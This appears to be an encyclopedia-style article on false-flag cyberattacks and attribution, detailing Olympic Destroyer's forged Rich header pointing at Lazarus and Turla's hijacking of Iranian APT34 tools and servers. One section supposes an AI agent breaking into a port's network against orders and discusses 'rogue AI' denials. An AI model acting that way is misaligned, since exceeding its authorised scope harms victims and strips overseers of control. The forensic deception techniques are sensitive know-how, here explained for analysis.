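# False-flag cyber operations and planted attribution evidence

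## How cyberattackers are identified and what counts as a false flag

A false-flag cyber operation is a cyberattack in which the attacker arranges the evidence so that investigators blame someone else. The name comes from naval warfare, where ships flew other countries' flags to deceive enemies. Maurer (2017), in *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace*, gives the example of the British ship Baralong, which flew the American flag during the First World War, while the United States was still at peace with Germany, and then fired on a German submarine. The evidence in a cyberattack consists of file contents, server addresses and work habits, most of which only specialists see. Two well-documented cases are the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics with the Olympic Destroyer malware, and the takeover of Iranian hackers' servers by Turla, a Russian espionage group.

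Governments and companies now run AI systems that can break into computers by themselves. A government or company accused of an attack may say that a "rogue AI" carried it out and that nobody ordered it. A rival government then has to decide whether to believe that claim, and past deceptions are part of the evidence it can use.

### Machine, group, government

Attribution means working out who carried out a cyberattack. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a Hoover Institution essay, Lin divides this into identifying the machine the attack came from, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. Security companies seldom learn the names of the people at the keyboard. Instead, they group attacks that share tools, servers or targets and give each group a label, such as Turla.

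Identifying the computer used in an attack does not identify the person operating it or the party responsible. In Lin's example, hostile traffic reaches a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco from the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which someone in Greece has broken into. The intruder is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime gang. Two weeks earlier, the gang's leader had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who mentioned having trouble with a Defense Department facility in San Francisco. Technical evidence from the computers can lead investigators back to Greece, but it cannot show who was at the keyboard, since a thief may have used the man's login. Nor can it settle whether to blame Greece, China, the gang or Russia, which Lin regards as a question of law and policy as well as fact.

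*Know your enemy and know yourself* (2019), a primer on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that investigators often cannot follow the chain of computers to its end without help from police in the country where they suspect the attacker is. They are unlikely to get that help if the country's own government is behind the attack. Most successful attributions therefore rely on similarities between a new attack and an older one whose perpetrator investigators already know, and forgers exploit this reliance.

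The US company Mandiant took one case through all three levels in 2013. It traced a long espionage campaign to blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and built profiles of several individuals, though it was unsure of their real names. It then concluded that the group, which it called APT1, was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The unit's mission and location matched the group's, and the victims came from industries that China had named as strategic. Mandiant still conceded, as Lin recounts, that another well-funded Chinese-speaking organisation might have been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

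### The evidence and what it costs to copy

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, US government investigators first examine an attack's methods and malware, then the servers behind it, and combine these with what analysts know about the attacker's intent. These clues differ widely in how easily an outsider could copy them and in who can verify them.

| Evidence | Cost for an outsider to copy | Who can check it |
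|---|---|---|
| Build data: timestamps, file paths, language settings | Close to nothing | Anyone with a copy of the malware |
| Malware code | Low once a sample or analysis is public, otherwise high | Anyone with a copy and older malware to compare |
| Servers | Low to imitate, high to take over | Hosting companies, internet providers, police, spy agencies |
| Working methods | Moderate, and rising with the length of the operation | The victim and the investigators it hires |
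| Choice of victims | High, unless the real target happens to suit the disguise | Companies with customers in many countries |
| Secret intelligence | Very high | The agency that holds it and the allies it tells |

Build data are traces of the programmer's computer in the finished program. Windows programs contain the time they were compiled, and some also contain a debug path, which names the folder where the programmer kept the files and often includes a user name. With enough samples, an analyst can reconstruct a team's working day and guess its time zone. But timestamps are easy to alter, as Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016) point out in *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks*. Maurer describes a more thorough disguise, in which the attacker employs hackers who know the framed country's language and keep its office hours. Build data from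 such a team would mislead analysts even if nobody had altered them.

Code is harder to judge. Programmers reuse functions that have worked for them before, so a shared routine can link new malware to old. Rani, Saha and Shukla (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution*, rate malware code, working methods and choice of victims as hard to fake, and servers, toolsets and public claims of responsibility as easy. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they seem to overstate how hard code is to fake. Security companies publish detailed analyses of the malware they catch. A rival who has read one or obtained a sample can reproduce a distinctive routine, so code is strong evidence only while nobody outside the group has had access to it.

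Researchers disagree about how reliably servers identify an attacker. Most malware contacts a command-and-control server, a computer from which attackers send orders to infected machines. These servers are expensive to maintain and groups tend to reuse them, so Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade call a reused server often the most telling sign that a known attacker has returned. Rani and colleagues put servers among the evidence that is easiest to manipulate. Both can be right, because they describe different acts. An attacker can easily write a rival's server address into malware, or cheaply rent a server in the rival's country, but has to break into a server the rival really operates before sending orders from it. Few investigators can tell these acts apart, because a company with software on the victim's machines has the malware but not the network traffic, which only the internet provider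 sees.

Working methods are how intruders get in, move from machine to machine and cover their tracks. Rani and colleagues reason that attackers cannot change these methods much without harming their own operation. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017), in *Walking in your enemy's shadow*, report that some groups still adopt the methods of others, using published research as a guide to what analysts expect to find.

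The choice of victims reflects what the attacker's sponsor wants. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade consider it harder to manipulate than technical traces because it involves real and publicly known conflicts. They also warn that analysts read their own political assumptions into it, and that some targets attract several attackers at once. If the framed party would have wanted to hit the same target, the forger needs no extra effort to make the choice of victim fit the disguise.

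Secret intelligence comes from intercepted messages, human spies and listening software that an agency has already placed in an adversary's network. This evidence is the most likely to show who gave an order. The Cipher Brief, an American security news outlet, recounts that the US National Security Agency reportedly broke into the networks linking North Korea to the internet in 2010, which probably explains why Washington blamed North Korea so quickly for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Dutch intelligence reportedly used the security camera outside Russian hackers' room to watch them come and go. To fake such evidence, an attacker would have to stage conversations for an eavesdropper without knowing where the eavesdropper is. But hardly anyone outside the agency can examine the evidence. Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco, observed in 2018 that organisations with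 such evidence may be the least willing to share it, since sharing could expose the source. Maurer adds that very few states can attribute attacks with high confidence. The Cipher Brief therefore sees the public, more than foreign spy agencies, as the audience for false flags.

Single clues are weak evidence, so investigators combine them. Lin compares this to several radars that each detect a faint target in the same place. Each sighting is doubtful, but if the radars work independently, they are unlikely to all be wrong. Clues are not independent when one forger chooses the code, the language setting and the server address together, so ten clues that agree may be no stronger evidence than one.

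### One intrusion, changed a detail at a time

Suppose hackers employed by a state called Ardia break into the computers of a port in Belland and run a wiper, malware that destroys data. They wrote the wiper themselves, rented their servers under invented names, and say nothing afterwards. Belland may never learn who did it. Ardia has hidden itself but has not directed suspicion at anyone else.

Suppose the hackers collect the port's passwords with Mimikatz, a free program that extracts them from a computer's memory. Hackers from Cormark, a neighbour on bad terms with Belland, also use Mimikatz, so a hasty analyst who compares the code blames Cormark. This attribution is wrong, but it is not a false flag because nobody planned the error. Real attackers also share tools. The Cipher Brief notes that a disk-wiping tool called RawDisk appeared in both the Sony attack and the 2012 attack on the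 oil company Saudi Aramco, which most observers blame on Iran.

The case becomes a false flag when Ardia's hackers copy a routine from Cormark's published malware into their wiper and change the file's language setting to match. These traces are planted evidence, which the hackers left deliberately to mislead investigators and make Belland blame Cormark. Under Maurer's definition, the attacker must pose as another actor "who actually exists", because a victim that retaliates will then strike that actor. Other writers are looser, and the ICRC primer uses the term for misleading traces in general. The narrower sense is more useful where retaliation is at stake. Had the hackers scattered phrases in five languages through the code, they would have planted evidence and wasted Belland's time, but Belland would have had no particular country to retaliate against.

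Suppose instead that an unknown "Free Harbour Brigade", invented by Ardia's hackers, claims the attack and posts some of the port's files. The Brigade is a front persona, like Guccifer 2.0, the supposed lone hacker whom Russian operatives invented in 2016 as cover for their breach of the US Democratic National Committee. A front persona hides the attacker without casting blame on a real bystander. But if the Brigade says it fights for a real separatist movement in Cormark, it becomes a false flag, because Belland now has somebody to punish. Maurer's list of false-flag methods includes an invented hacktivist group that claims a tie to Islamic State.

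Hijacking, which means using another hacking group's tools, servers or victims without its consent, is harder for an investigator to deal with. For example, Cormark's spies might have infected the port months earlier, and Ardia's hackers might then break into Cormark's command-and-control server and send the wiper from there. According to Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, an agency may get into this position through fourth-party collection, which means spying by tapping what another state's hackers have already stolen or broken into. The passive form intercepts data on its way between the victim, the server and the hackers, and leaves almost nothing for outsiders to observe. In the active form, the agency breaks into the server itself and installs a hidden way back in. At this stage it is only collecting information, but once it sends commands from the server, its actions look like those of the server's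 owner.

Whether the hijacked attack on the port is a false flag depends on why Ardia did it. Ardia may have wanted Cormark to take the blame, or it may have used Cormark's existing access just to save itself some work. The traces could be identical in both cases, and a search for forged clues would find none, because Cormark's malware really was in the port and the order really did come from Cormark's server.

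Finally, suppose Belland correctly accuses Ardia of the attack, and Ardia denies it. A denial alone doesn't change the evidence. It succeeds when the accuser cannot show enough evidence to refute it, or will not for fear of exposing its spies. The accused state then has plausible deniability. Planted evidence strengthens that deniability, and so do honest mistakes. Talos warned that a country could defend itself by citing a false attribution that outside analysts had published in good faith.

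### Admitting the attack and denying the intent

Now suppose Ardia concedes that the wiper came from its defence ministry's computers, but says that an AI agent being tested there broke into the port on its own. An AI agent is a program that can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Ardia is making a rogue-AI claim, which is a statement by a government or company that a rogue AI carried out an attack and nobody ordered it. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control and against the intentions of those who built or run it. A directed operation, by contrast, is an attack that a person or government ordered, whether a human or an AI carried it out. If an officer told the agent to wipe the port, the attack was a directed operation, just as it would have been if the officer had given the order to a human hacker.

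Definitions of lost control vary in strictness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves the term for a system that has departed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress in September 2025, had a broader definition that included systems that act contrary to human instruction or beyond their intended scope. If an agent entered the port's network against orders and its operators shut it down before it did lasting damage, the incident would meet the bill's definition but not the institute's, although the agent would still have been a rogue AI while it was inside.

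Some cases fit neither label well. Lin describes organisations in which a leader states a general aim and a subordinate, trying to serve it, goes further than the leader wanted. Responsibility would have been just as unclear if an Ardian officer had told the agent to make trouble for Belland's trade and never mentioned the port.

A false flag misleads investigators about which machine or group carried out an attack, so that someone else is blamed. A government that blames a rogue AI admits that the attack came from its own systems and denies only the intent. Much of the evidence that exposes a false flag, such as code, servers and build data, would merely confirm what Ardia has already said, because the dispute is about what orders were given. Lin's nearest parallel is a government that blames a rogue captain after its warship fires a missile at an American vessel. Lin argues that because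 states answer for their armed forces, that government would have to prove its story, for instance by allowing interviews with the crew or handing over the captain's orders and the recordings from the bridge. Lin considers it unclear how far the same rule applies to cyberattacks. For an AI agent, the closest equivalents are the instructions its operators gave it and the logs of what it did. Those are on Ardia's own computers, and Belland can read them only if Ardia hands them over or Belland's spies already have a copy.

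## The Olympic Destroyer attack and its forged clues

On 9 February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Its developers had made it resemble the work of Lazarus, a hacking group attributed to North Korea. Anyone with a copy of the malware can check that they forged at least one of the resemblances, so it is an unusually firm example of planted evidence. Identifying the forgers required other kinds of evidence and took much longer.

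### The attack

Wired journalist Andy Greenberg described the attack on the podcast Darknet Diaries. Sang-jin Oh, who ran the Games' computer systems, was in the stadium for the countdown to 8 pm when his phone filled with messages. Malware was wiping the domain controllers, the servers that control logins to the other systems. The Wi-Fi, the venues' television screens and the official app failed, and some ticket holders couldn't get in without the app. Oh's staff got the app working again, but the malware kept wiping the servers they rebuilt, so around midnight they took the whole network offline. The Korean security company AhnLab helped them isolate the malicious file. They had everything running again shortly before 8 am, in time for the day's competitions.

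*OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, identifies three places where the attackers released the malware: the organisers' network, ski resort hotels, and Atos, a French company that provided computer services. At one resort, which was not an official venue, they ran it on the server that controlled the ski lifts and gates, and both stopped working. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six Russian officers reports thousands of affected computers, most of them apparently at an unnamed technology company whose role matches that of Atos. The attackers infected only 30 of the organising committee's computers.

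Olympic Destroyer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Three days after the attack, Mercer and Rascagneres, two researchers at Talos, described how it worked. On each machine, the worm collected passwords from the web browsers and Windows, then built a new copy of itself with those passwords added. It used the passwords and PsExec, a legitimate Microsoft tool for running programs remotely, to install the new copy on other machines. Because each copy contained the passwords collected so far, Kaspersky could compare copies and trace each outbreak back to where it began.

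The worm also carried a wiper that deleted Windows' backups, switched off its repair functions, cleared the event logs and disabled all services, so that the computer could not start again after shutting down. The wiper also overwrote files on shared network drives, usually for an hour before the shutdown, but left files on the computer's own disk alone. The attackers had administrators' passwords and could have destroyed far more. Kaspersky offered several guesses about why they held back, including that the attackers were practising false flags and wanted to see how analysts reacted.

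### Resemblances to three countries' hackers

Suspicion fell on Russia, China and North Korea within days. Talos noticed on 12 February that the malware worked much like NotPetya and BadRabbit, two destructive worms from 2017 that researchers widely believed to be Russian. On the same day the Israeli company Intezer reported code in common with Chinese groups. On 14 February the American intelligence company Recorded Future published *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, which added small overlaps with Lazarus. The company's analysts declined to name a culprit and suggested that such a mixture of similarities might itself be a sign of a false flag.

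Talos went through the main clues again later that month, starting with a file name. Olympic Destroyer checks whether the computer contains a file called evtchk.txt. Bluenoroff, the offshoot of Lazarus that robs banks, had used the names evtdiag.exe, evtsys.exe and evtchk.bat in its 2016 theft from a bank in Bangladesh. Talos considered this a weak clue because the British company BAE Systems had published the names and anybody could have copied them.

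The wiping routine was a better match. Olympic Destroyer and Bluenoroff's wiper both overwrite only the first 4,096 bytes of a large file, which ruins it faster than erasing the whole file would. Talos found this exact logic in no other malware. Kaspersky found the match less convincing because only Bluenoroff's version then renames and deletes the file. BAE Systems had also published this routine, in May 2016, so an outsider could have imitated it.

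Kaspersky found another similarity to Lazarus: some components needed a password to start. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with a password that the operator had to type, which kept analysts from reading the contents. Its passwords were at least 30 characters long and were never stored in the malware. Olympic Destroyer's password was "123", and the worm had to carry it because no operator was present to type it. A password stored in the malware doesn't protect the contents, so Kaspersky doubted that Lazarus would have used one.

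The clues pointing to China emerged when Intezer compared Olympic Destroyer with a library of older malware. It found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Talos pointed out that APT3 had based its tool on Mimikatz, the free password extractor, so the shared code may come from there.

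Intezer's other finding is harder to dismiss. The function that generates encryption keys in Olympic Destroyer matched one that Intezer had seen only in malware from APT10, another Chinese group. If the function was unique to APT10, either somebody copied it or the attackers and APT10 shared a source. But Intezer could check only the code in its own library, so the function may also exist elsewhere. An analyst in Recorded Future's *False Flags From Olympic Destroyer* called the overlap with the two Chinese groups "super, super small".

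The last clue involved EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Olympic Destroyer loads four data structures that also appear in a public demonstration of EternalBlue, but never uses them. Because NotPetya had used EternalBlue to spread, the structures suggested a connection between NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. Microsoft announced that Olympic Destroyer used EternalRomance, a related method, but later withdrew the claim. Talos thought the author had probably planted the structures as a trap, but said they might be remnants of a feature left out of the final version.

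The second explanation seems more plausible now than it did then. The US Department of Justice alleges that two of the developers of Olympic Destroyer had also worked on NotPetya, so they would already have had such code. A team trying to frame North Korea also had little reason to add a link to malware that researchers already blamed on Russia.

The similarity to NotPetya was the one that eventually led to the right author, but in February 2018 it was no stronger than the others. Both worms spread with the same legitimate Windows tools and passed stolen passwords between components in the same way. Kaspersky compared the two worms' routines for clearing logs and deleting backups and found that nobody had copied the code. Any attacker could have read the commands themselves on security blogs.

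### How the Rich header gave the forgery away

When programmers build a Windows program with Microsoft's tools, a compiler turns each source file into a separate part, and a linker joins these parts with ready-made library code into one file. The linker also adds a small block of data near the start of the file, in a format Microsoft has never documented. Analysts call this block the Rich header, after the word "Rich" near its end. The linker scrambles the block with a simple cipher and leaves the key right after that word, so anyone who knows the format can read it.

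Kaspersky compares the header's contents to a bill of materials. Each entry records a tool, its build, and how many of the program's parts it made. For example, a program with three C++ source files has an entry for the C++ compiler with the number three. Two files with identical headers should therefore come from the same set of tools, and probably from the same project.

The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to one in Bluenoroff's malware and matched no other file, harmless or malicious, in Kaspersky's collection. Together with the wiping routine and the file name, this looked like proof, and Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) acknowledges that the company's researchers initially concluded that Lazarus was responsible.

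The researchers had found the match on 13 February but did not publish it, because other evidence did not fit. The intruders at the hotel they were investigating had used different methods from Lazarus, and the North Korean leader's sister was a guest at the ceremony. One of the researchers, Igor Soumenkov, then asked whether the header described the program it was in.

The header does not match Olympic Destroyer's wiper. It lists parts made with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the late 1990s, which is correct for the Bluenoroff sample. But the wiper refers to mscoree.dll, a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it begins with a start-up routine that only Visual Studio 2010 supplies. A standard linker would have listed the 2010 tools, but this header omits them and lists Visual Studio 6 parts that are nowhere in the program.

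Kaspersky reconstructed the wiper's source code and built it with Visual Studio 2010 to see what a genuine header would look like. The new program was almost identical to the wiper, but its header was completely different.

| Parts listed | Header found in the wiper | Header after Kaspersky's rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| C parts | 11, from Visual Studio 6 | 58, from Visual Studio 2010 |
| C++ parts | 3, from Visual Studio 6 | 14, from Visual Studio 2010 |
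| Assembly-language parts | 5, from an assembler of the older era | 8, from Visual Studio 2010 |
| Links to Windows libraries | 7, from a 2003 kit | 11, from a 2008 kit |
| Imported functions | 77 | 99 |

Somebody must have copied the header from a Bluenoroff file and pasted it over the real one, because no programming accident produces this result. *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* (Rascagnères and Mercer, 2018), from Talos, also reports that the program was built with Visual Studio 2010 and carried a copied header. It names Visual Studio 2003 as Bluenoroff's toolset, while Kaspersky names version 6, but the finding holds either way because neither version could have produced the wiper. The paper also notes that automatic code-comparison tools usually ignore the Rich header, so the forgers were counting on a human expert to look there.

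A second copy of the wiper supports the finding. Someone in France, where Atos has its headquarters, uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. This copy does not wait an hour before shutting the computer down, and its Rich header appears to be genuine. According to its timestamp, the attackers built it at 10:42:19 GMT. The US Department of Justice later said they launched the wiper inside the technology company's network at about 7:42 pm Korean time, which is 10:42 GMT.

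The timestamp is credible because it agrees with a launch time that prosecutors published more than two years later. With the usual delay, the computers would have shut down well after the ceremony began. The attackers seem to have removed the delay at the last minute and, in their hurry, forgotten to paste in the false header. If so, they normally added the header by hand, as a separate step after the file was finished.

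Kaspersky published its proof on 8 March 2018, 27 days after the attack. Soumenkov told a conference that day that his team had "100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group", according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* (2018). The header alone does not justify that confidence. It proves that someone deliberately copied data from Bluenoroff's malware, but Lazarus could have done so itself, hoping that analysts would uncover the forgery and conclude that someone was framing North Korea. Kaspersky considered this double bluff improbable because it would have failed if analysts had been less skilled or less persistent. That reasoning about attackers' likely behaviour is sensible, but much less certain than the finding about the header.

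### Which clues the attackers planted

The discovery of the forged header also cast doubt on the other North Korean clues. The Bluenoroff sample with the matching header also contains the wiping routine, so the forger could have found both in that one file. BAE Systems' articles on the same group gave the file names. The clues agreed with each other because they probably had a single source.

| Clue | Suggested culprit | Did the attackers plant it? |
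|---|---|---|
| Rich header | Bluenoroff | Certainly |
| Wiping only the first 4,096 bytes | Bluenoroff | Almost certainly |
| Check for evtchk.txt | Bluenoroff | Very probably |
| Password-protected components | Lazarus | Possibly |
| Code shared with an APT3 tool | China | Probably not, since both tools derive from Mimikatz |
| Key-generation function | APT10, China | Unknown |
| Unused EternalBlue structures | NotPetya's authors | Unknown, perhaps leftovers |

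The first verdict is proven, but the others are inferences, and those about China are the weakest. The header makes sense only as a deliberate imitation, and nobody has found a similar feature pointing to China. The governments that later accused Russia also differ on China. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) accuses the attackers of posing as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. The US Department of Justice alleges that they imitated "other hacking groups" but names only Lazarus. Britain may have had secret evidence of a Chinese disguise, or may have relied on the overlaps that Intezer reported. On the public evidence, the attackers meant to frame North Korea but may not have meant to frame China.

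### Tracing the attack to Russian military intelligence

The first specific accusation against Russia came from two unnamed US officials with access to secret intelligence. Shortly before the closing ceremony on 25 February 2018, they told the Washington Post that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had broken into the Olympic computers and tried to make North Korea look responsible. The story, reprinted in the Press Herald (2018), cited a US intelligence report from that month, according to which the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic-related computers in early February. It also named the unit involved, the Main Center for Special Technology, and described how the unit had used North Korean internet addresses as part of the disguise. Talos and Kaspersky mention no such addresses in their analyses.

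Outsiders could not check any of this, as the American security expert Schneier (2018) pointed out a few days later in *Russians Hacked the Olympics*. He also doubted the reported motive, revenge for Russia's exclusion from the Games over doping, and thought an attacker who framed North Korea was more likely to want trouble between the two Koreas and the United States. Kaspersky dismissed articles based on anonymous sources as rumour.

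Other investigators started from the emails used to prepare the attack. From late 2017, somebody had been sending Word documents with hidden malicious code to people connected with the Games. CrowdStrike's *Malicious Spear-Phishing Campaign Targets Upcoming Winter Olympics in South Korea* (2018) examines one that was made to look as if it came from South Korea's National Counter-Terrorism Center. At that stage, nothing linked the emails to a wiper.

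Kaspersky linked one of the documents to the attack in two ways. Its code closely resembled a backdoor found in the network of an Olympic Destroyer victim, including in how it encrypted its traffic and sent the key to the server. The document also contained a stray reference to NordVPN, a commercial service that hides a user's internet address, and the person who rented the attackers' server in Argentina had connected to it through NordVPN. The investigators traced the server to a reseller in Bulgaria. They traced a related web domain to the contact address of a small network in Kazakhstan, but could follow it no further.

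They also noticed that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group better known as Fancy Bear, had used the same commercial services. This was weak evidence, since anyone can rent them with bitcoin. Fancy Bear is part of the GRU, but US prosecutors later charged a different GRU unit.

Michael Matonis, an analyst at the US security company FireEye, got further by examining documents and domains, as Greenberg recounts in his book *Sandworm*. Matonis linked the Olympic documents to earlier ones aimed at Ukrainian targets because the same tool had produced them. He then followed the servers behind them to a domain that hackers had used in 2016 against US state election boards. A two-year trail of servers and domains is much harder to plant than a copied header. It led only to a group of hackers, though, and naming the officers took evidence from outside the malware and the domains.

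On 15 October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, the military number of the unit that the officials had named in February 2018. The US Department of Justice made the charges public four days later. They connect the emails, the servers and the wiper to particular people:

- Anatoliy Kovalev wrote a fake message from the counter-terrorism centre on 28 December 2017. It used a tool for hiding data in images that had been public for only eight days.
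- Artem Ochichenko created email accounts for a further round of deception, using infrastructure that also served in the wiper attack.
- Petr Pliskin and Yuriy Andrienko developed parts of Olympic Destroyer. In January 2018 Pliskin worked on the code that made computers fail to restart.
- About 40 minutes after the wiper's launch, members of the group logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news about one of their targets.

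Prosecutors allege that the officers studied Lazarus's malware, including its wipers, in the months before the attack so that they could imitate it. If this is right, the disguise was part of the plan from early on. Kovalev was already under indictment for conspiring to hack people and organisations that ran the 2016 US elections, according to the department's press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020).

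Britain also accused Unit 74455 on the day the charges became public, putting the probability that it was responsible at 95 per cent or more. *APT44* (Roncone, Black and colleagues, 2024), a report by Mandiant, once part of FireEye, reaches the same conclusion from the company's own long record of the group's operations.

The charges have not been tested in court. The indictment describes what individual officers wrote, searched for and logged in to. Malware does not contain that information, so prosecutors must have obtained it from account records, servers or spies, but they do not state which. The US Department of Justice thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter and Britain's intelligence services for their help, so company records probably played a part. Readers can check the Rich header themselves, but they have to trust the American and British governments for the officers' names. Private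 researchers who followed the servers and documents did identify the same group.

Preparations for the campaign began before the ban that the US Department of Justice presents as its motive. The International Olympic Committee banned Russia from competing under its own flag on 5 December 2017. By the department's own chronology, the officers began preparing their emails in early November and the wiper attack on 4 December. The server in Argentina that Kaspersky traced was bought on 10 October. Either the GRU expected the ban or it was acting on the longer dispute over doping, which had already kept 111 Russian athletes out of the 2016 Summer Olympics.

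The charges came thirty-two months after the attack, and the forged clues can explain only a small part of that delay. US officials had blamed the GRU within about two weeks, before Kaspersky published its proof of the forgery. But they kept their evidence secret, so for most of that time the public had evidence that the clues were forged but not of who forged them. Rascagnères and Mercer, who had studied the malware since the first weekend, still saw no "clear smoking gun" in October 2018.

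## Turla's takeover of Iranian hacking infrastructure

The makers of Olympic Destroyer imitated North Korean hackers from the outside, with the help of published research and malware samples. At about the same time, Turla, another Russian group, broke into the systems of the Iranian hackers whose traces it left behind. It stole their tools and passwords and sent its own malware to victims through their servers.

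Turla has been active since at least 2004 and breached the US Department of Defense in 2008, according to the Slovak security company ESET. It spies mainly on governments and embassies, and its own malware includes a toolkit called Snake. According to Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024), the US government attributes Turla to Center 16, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) that intercepts and decrypts communications. The Iranian group is APT34, also called OilRig or Crambus. Researchers at FireEye and other companies say it works for the Iranian government.

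### Why spies break into other spies' servers

Guerrero-Saade and Raiu's 2017 paper on fourth-party collection describes what an agency can gain from a rival's server besides the stolen documents. A rival's long interest in one computer suggests that it is worth spying on, so the agency can skip a search of the whole network that might be detected. The server may also hold attack tools and source code that the agency can reuse. Some backdoors, the programs that let intruders return to a computer, install whatever they receive without checking who sent it. The agency can use such a backdoor to put its own malware on the victim's machine and then delete the rival's.

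Hackers often protect their own servers badly. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu observe that skill at breaking into computers does not carry over to defending them. Lumen Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of an American network company, adds that hackers can't safely run modern security software, because such software has exposed previously unknown hacking tools to the companies that make it. Hackers also routinely delete logs, including any that would have shown them an intruder.

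In 2017 there was little public evidence of hackers breaking into other hackers' systems. Kaspersky had found an outsider's backdoor on the main server of the espionage group NetTraveler, whose operators didn't need one because they already controlled the machine. In another case, somebody had added an invisible image to the control panel of the group Crouching Yeti, which made the hackers' browsers contact an address in China whenever they logged in. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu thought the Chinese address was probably a crude false flag, meant to mislead the hackers if they noticed the image. They could not say who was responsible in either case.

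### What Turla took and how it used it

On 21 October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a joint account of Turla's operation. The two versions, NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) and NSA (2019), are almost identical. Both describe the victims of the theft only as "Iranian", but officials told reporters that the group was APT34.

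Turla installed its own malware on the systems the Iranians used to run their operations and copied data back to its servers. The data included keylogger records of what the Iranian hackers typed as they worked. Turla also obtained lists of the Iranians' current victims, passwords for their servers, and the code needed to build Neuron, one of their backdoors. That code let Turla run Neuron without going through any Iranian server.

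Turla first tested Neuron and a related tool, Nautilus, on computers it already controlled through Snake, then installed them on new victims' computers. The agencies found the tools on many networks, with a large cluster in the Middle East that included military establishments, government departments and universities.

Turla also searched for a web shell that the Iranians had already installed as a backdoor. A web shell is a small script hidden on a web server that carries out commands sent to it in ordinary-looking web requests. Recorded Future's *Swallowing the Snake's Tail* identifies this one, with high confidence, as TwoFace, APT34's main web shell. Turla ran the search from networks infected with Snake and covered addresses in at least 35 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Investigators recovered a log from one of these networks that covered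 more than 3,500 addresses and labeled possible finds "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!!", with a note on how certain the match was. Turla used the working shells it found to get into networks and install other tools.

Turla logged in to the control panels of Poison Frog, another Iranian backdoor, from its own servers. It then used the panels to order infected computers to download Turla's tools. According to The Moscow Times' *Hacking the Hackers*, British officials said Turla had used Iranian tools and servers to break into organisations in at least 20 countries over 18 months.

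The American security company Symantec had described one of these break-ins, on the network of an organisation in the Middle East, four months earlier in *Waterbug*, a paper named after its label for Turla.

| Date | Event | Tool and server |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Earliest sign of an intruder | APT34's |
| 11 January 2018 | A task scheduler appears on one computer | Turla's tool |
| 12 January 2018 | A modified Mimikatz, the password extractor, arrives on the same computer | Probably Turla's tool, sent from APT34's server |
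| 12 January 2018 | Intruders infect two more computers, one of which APT34 had apparently never touched | Turla's tools, with no sign of APT34's servers |
| 5 September 2018 | A similar Mimikatz arrives on another computer | Turla's tool, delivered by Turla's backdoor Neptun |

### How investigators told the two groups apart

The agencies knew which servers had connected to the backdoors on victims' computers, and in what order. In some cases, someone using an address that researchers had linked to Iranian hackers installed the backdoor, and an address belonging to Turla later connected to the same copy. Iranian hackers would have had no reason to install Neuron if it had been Turla's own tool. This argument depends on the addresses being attributed correctly, and the agencies took the Iranian attributions from the wider security community.

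The backdoors also required secret keys. The web shell, for example, accepted commands only in encrypted cookies, the small pieces of data that a browser sends with a request, so someone who found it by chance could not have used it. Turla must therefore have had the keys, and the agencies thought it probably had the Iranians' control software too. However, the Iranians could have handed over the keys willingly.

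The scanning makes it unlikely that the Iranians were cooperating with Turla, because a partner would have told Turla where the web shells were and it would not have had to test thousands of addresses to find them. The NCSC and NSA concluded that Turla knew a great deal about the Iranian tools but not everywhere they were installed, and that the Iranians almost certainly did not know what it was doing. Turla had also stolen lists of active victims, which would seem to make scanning unnecessary. However, the agencies do not date the theft or the scanning, so Turla may have scanned before it had the lists, or the lists may have covered only some of the Iranians' operations. An ally might also share its keys and keep its victims secret, but Turla would hardly need to infect an ally's systems and record its typing.

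Outsiders cannot repeat this analysis because the only technical clues the agencies published were two phrases from the scanning log. They withheld the connection records. That makes their findings harder to verify than the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, which anyone with a copy of the malware can check. Symantec's findings do provide independent support, since the company worked from its own data and published fingerprints of the files.

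Symantec's case rested on showing that the copy of Mimikatz sent from the Iranian server was Turla's. Somebody had removed nearly everything except the function that steals passwords. Turla often rewrote public tools this way, and APT34 was not known for it. A known Turla tool had also delivered the same file to a British educational institution in 2017. The file also had an unusual packer, a layer of code that disguises a program's contents, and Symantec had otherwise seen this packer only on Turla's malware.

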